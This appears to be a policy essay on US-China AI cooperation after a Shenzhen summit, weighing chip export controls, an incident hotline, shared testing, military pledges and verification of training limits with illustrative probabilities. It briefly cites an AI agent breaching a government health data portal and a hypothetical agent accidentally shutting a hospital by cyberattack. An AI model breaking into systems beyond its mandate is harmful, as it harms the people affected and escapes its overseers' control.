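On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* describes these as interim rules. The best American chip that China can still buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier.

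China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides couldn't settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. One obvious countermeasure was to let the suspension of China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US expire as scheduled later that month. Xi still met Trump at the airport, and their talks went ahead.

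Nothing in the September texts covers chips, so the US didn't break a promise by issuing the rules. The rules are evidence that Washington won't give up a competitive advantage to improve the mood before a summit. But the meeting went ahead, which suggests that modest cooperation on AI can survive a good deal of hostility elsewhere.

The rules could help or hurt a future limit. In Gan's model, slower Chinese research would make a pause easier to monitor. An American official could sincerely defend the rules on those grounds, but a Chinese official couldn't tell that motive from a plan to win the AI race.

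By curtailing rentals, the US has also gained something to offer China. It could restore access in return for verified restraint, and withdraw it again at short notice. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s, so licences for that chip may be a weak incentive. Beijing's objections to the new rules suggest that it would value rented access to better chips more, although it could easily object even if it cared little about access. Chinese commentators expect tighter controls to push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the offer will lose value every year.

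A president may not be free to make it anyway. The Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January, according to William Yang of the International Crisis Group. China could not be sure how long any supply of American computing would last.

### Five possible steps

| Step | Gain from cheating | Ease of checking | Loss if the other side defects |
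|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Hides an embarrassing accident | Partial, because victims notice some incidents themselves | Small |
| Shared testing practice | Keeps the best tests private | Fairly easy for released models, hard for unreleased ones | Small, unless the tests reveal how to do harm |
| Human control of major military action | Faster decisions in a war | Very hard | Slight in peacetime, perhaps severe in a war |
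| Reporting of large training runs | Hides how far ahead a country is | Large data centres are visible, but their work isn't | Moderate, because honest reports reveal plans |
| Binding limit on training runs | Months of extra progress, or lasting dominance | Needs inspections that neither side has accepted | Perhaps irreversible |

The incident channel comes first because each side has a selfish reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an AI system that accidentally carries out a cyberattack and shuts down a hospital. If the hospital were in Shanghai and the system belonged to an American company, the US government would badly want China to know that the attack was an accident.

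Telling China that the incident was an accident isn't enough, because an attacker would say the same. But the US could hand over the system's login details and a way to stop it. Suppose Chinese officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%, and expect the US to supply working details within an hour in 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. If the details arrive in that time, the chance of an attack falls to 5%. If they don't, it rises to 66%. So if a channel exists but nobody is ready to answer it, Chinese officials could mistake an accident for an attack.

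A few invented payoffs show how little trust the channel needs. Let having no channel be worth 0 to each side, and let honest use by both be worth 5, because it prevents some accidental crises. A country that reports honestly while the other keeps quiet loses 0.5, since it has admitted a mistake and learned nothing. The quiet country gets 3, because it hears about the other's accidents but can't explain its own. Silence pays less than honesty when the other side is honest, so by the earlier formula for the trust dilemma, a country needs only

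0.5 / (0.5 + 2) = 20%

confidence in the other to use the channel honestly.

A limit on training runs needs far more trust than the hotline does. In Gan's example, no amount of trust was enough without monitoring, and even with the stronger monitoring considered earlier, each state still needed 52% confidence in the other. A mistake about the limit could leave a country unable to respond, whereas one about the hotline would cause only some embarrassment.

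Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He suggested starting with cases where AI agents break into computers in either country. Australia has said that this already happened there, when an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

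Sharing testing methods is the next easiest step. Bessent said before Shenzhen that both sides expected to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models. American officials can partly check what Chinese officials tell them, because Chinese companies release many of their models and CAISI already tests them. Chinese officials can check much less about American models that stay inside the company. A test for whether a model can help design a pathogen may also reveal how to design one, so the exchange would have to begin with less sensitive material, such as how testers keep a model from recognising that it is being tested.

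A promise to keep humans in control of major military action is nearly impossible to verify. A foreign inspector would need access to the command system, and an officer's presence proves little if the officer approves whatever the machine recommends. The promise may hold in peacetime anyway, because neither president wants to lose control of the armed forces. It would be hardest to keep in a fast war, when the side that waited for human approval might lose aircraft or ships to one that didn't. The Lima statement was narrower and easier to keep, since most leaders would want a few minutes' delay before using nuclear weapons.

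Of the possible first steps, reporting large training runs is the closest to limiting them. Each government would declare runs above some threshold, perhaps three months after they ended, and the other would compare the declarations with what its satellites and spies had seen. An omission would be embarrassing but not disastrous. Outsiders already know more about Chinese training runs than about American ones, so the US would give up more secrecy than China. It might ask for something in return, such as a list of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

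### Whether small steps add up

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to install a hotline. Two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and in 1972 they agreed to limit missile launchers. Someone who favours small steps can cite this sequence, but the Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The hotline helped the two governments manage the arms race but did little to stop it.

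A channel also helps only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary.

Small steps could help a later limit in a few ways. A law that requires companies to report accidents can be extended to cover training runs. Officials who have handled a dozen minor incidents together will know whom to call about a suspicious data centre. If calls between experts cleared up half of the false alarms in the earlier example, the risk of wrongly ending an honest agreement within two years would fall from 21% to 11%.

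Regular reports could also give some evidence of whether a country intends to keep to the limit. Suppose US officials think there is a 30% chance that China will eventually break it. They also think that if China planned to do so, it would already be misreporting its training runs, and the US would have a 5% chance of noticing each month. After a year without a discrepancy, their estimate should fall from 30% to 19%. But a patient government would report truthfully until the day it broke the limit, so a year of accurate reports would not help the US detect such a plan.

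Confidence-building addresses doubts about the other side's present behaviour, but its main weakness is that measures such as a hotline don't reduce the gain from a later breakout or increase the penalty for it. A slow decade of trust-building would also give both countries time to accumulate chips.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to stop, but McGuire thought dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks a conversation about risk is the easiest place to start. If that conversation convinced both governments that they were likely to lose control of AI, each would expect to gain less from winning a race.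 This seems the strongest reason to hold the talks, but it depends on the evidence being alarming, which diplomacy cannot ensure.

The United States and China should take the easy steps now, without waiting until they trust each other, and start work on verification at the same time. A hotline is worth having even if no treaty follows, but it becomes harmful if officials use it as an excuse to put off the harder work on verification.

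### What movement toward a limit would look like

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. But a government that intended to win the AI race could have made the same gesture, so such warmth is a poor guide to its intentions.

The early signs would be administrative. Each government would name an office to run the incident channel, make a test call, and publish the same definition of an incident. The two would also issue a single text of the military pledge, so that people would not have to compare a television interview with a Chinese readout to learn its terms. Laws requiring companies to report serious incidents and large training runs to their own government would be more significant, because each government needs that information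 to make honest declarations.

Verification would come next. The governments might exchange lists of their largest data centres, let each other's experts visit one, or jointly test a sealed cluster for checking training records. One visit wouldn't prove much about a whole country, but it would show that security officials had accepted the principle of outside inspection. A verification budget in the hundreds of millions of dollars, up from a few million in 2024 and 2025, would show the same.

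The most convincing first step would be one that a government planning to race would be most reluctant to take. The US could postpone a large run and let Chinese observers confirm that the chips were idle or serving customers. China could do the same in exchange for a month of rented American computing, renewable if the next check went well. Each government would give up something it could use against the other, and would learn within weeks whether the other had kept its side of the agreement.

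Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. A published procedure for the incident channel would be a reasonable result of that meeting. New chip controls or a renewed ban on mineral exports wouldn't necessarily end the talks, but either would make the concessions needed for a training limit harder to obtain.
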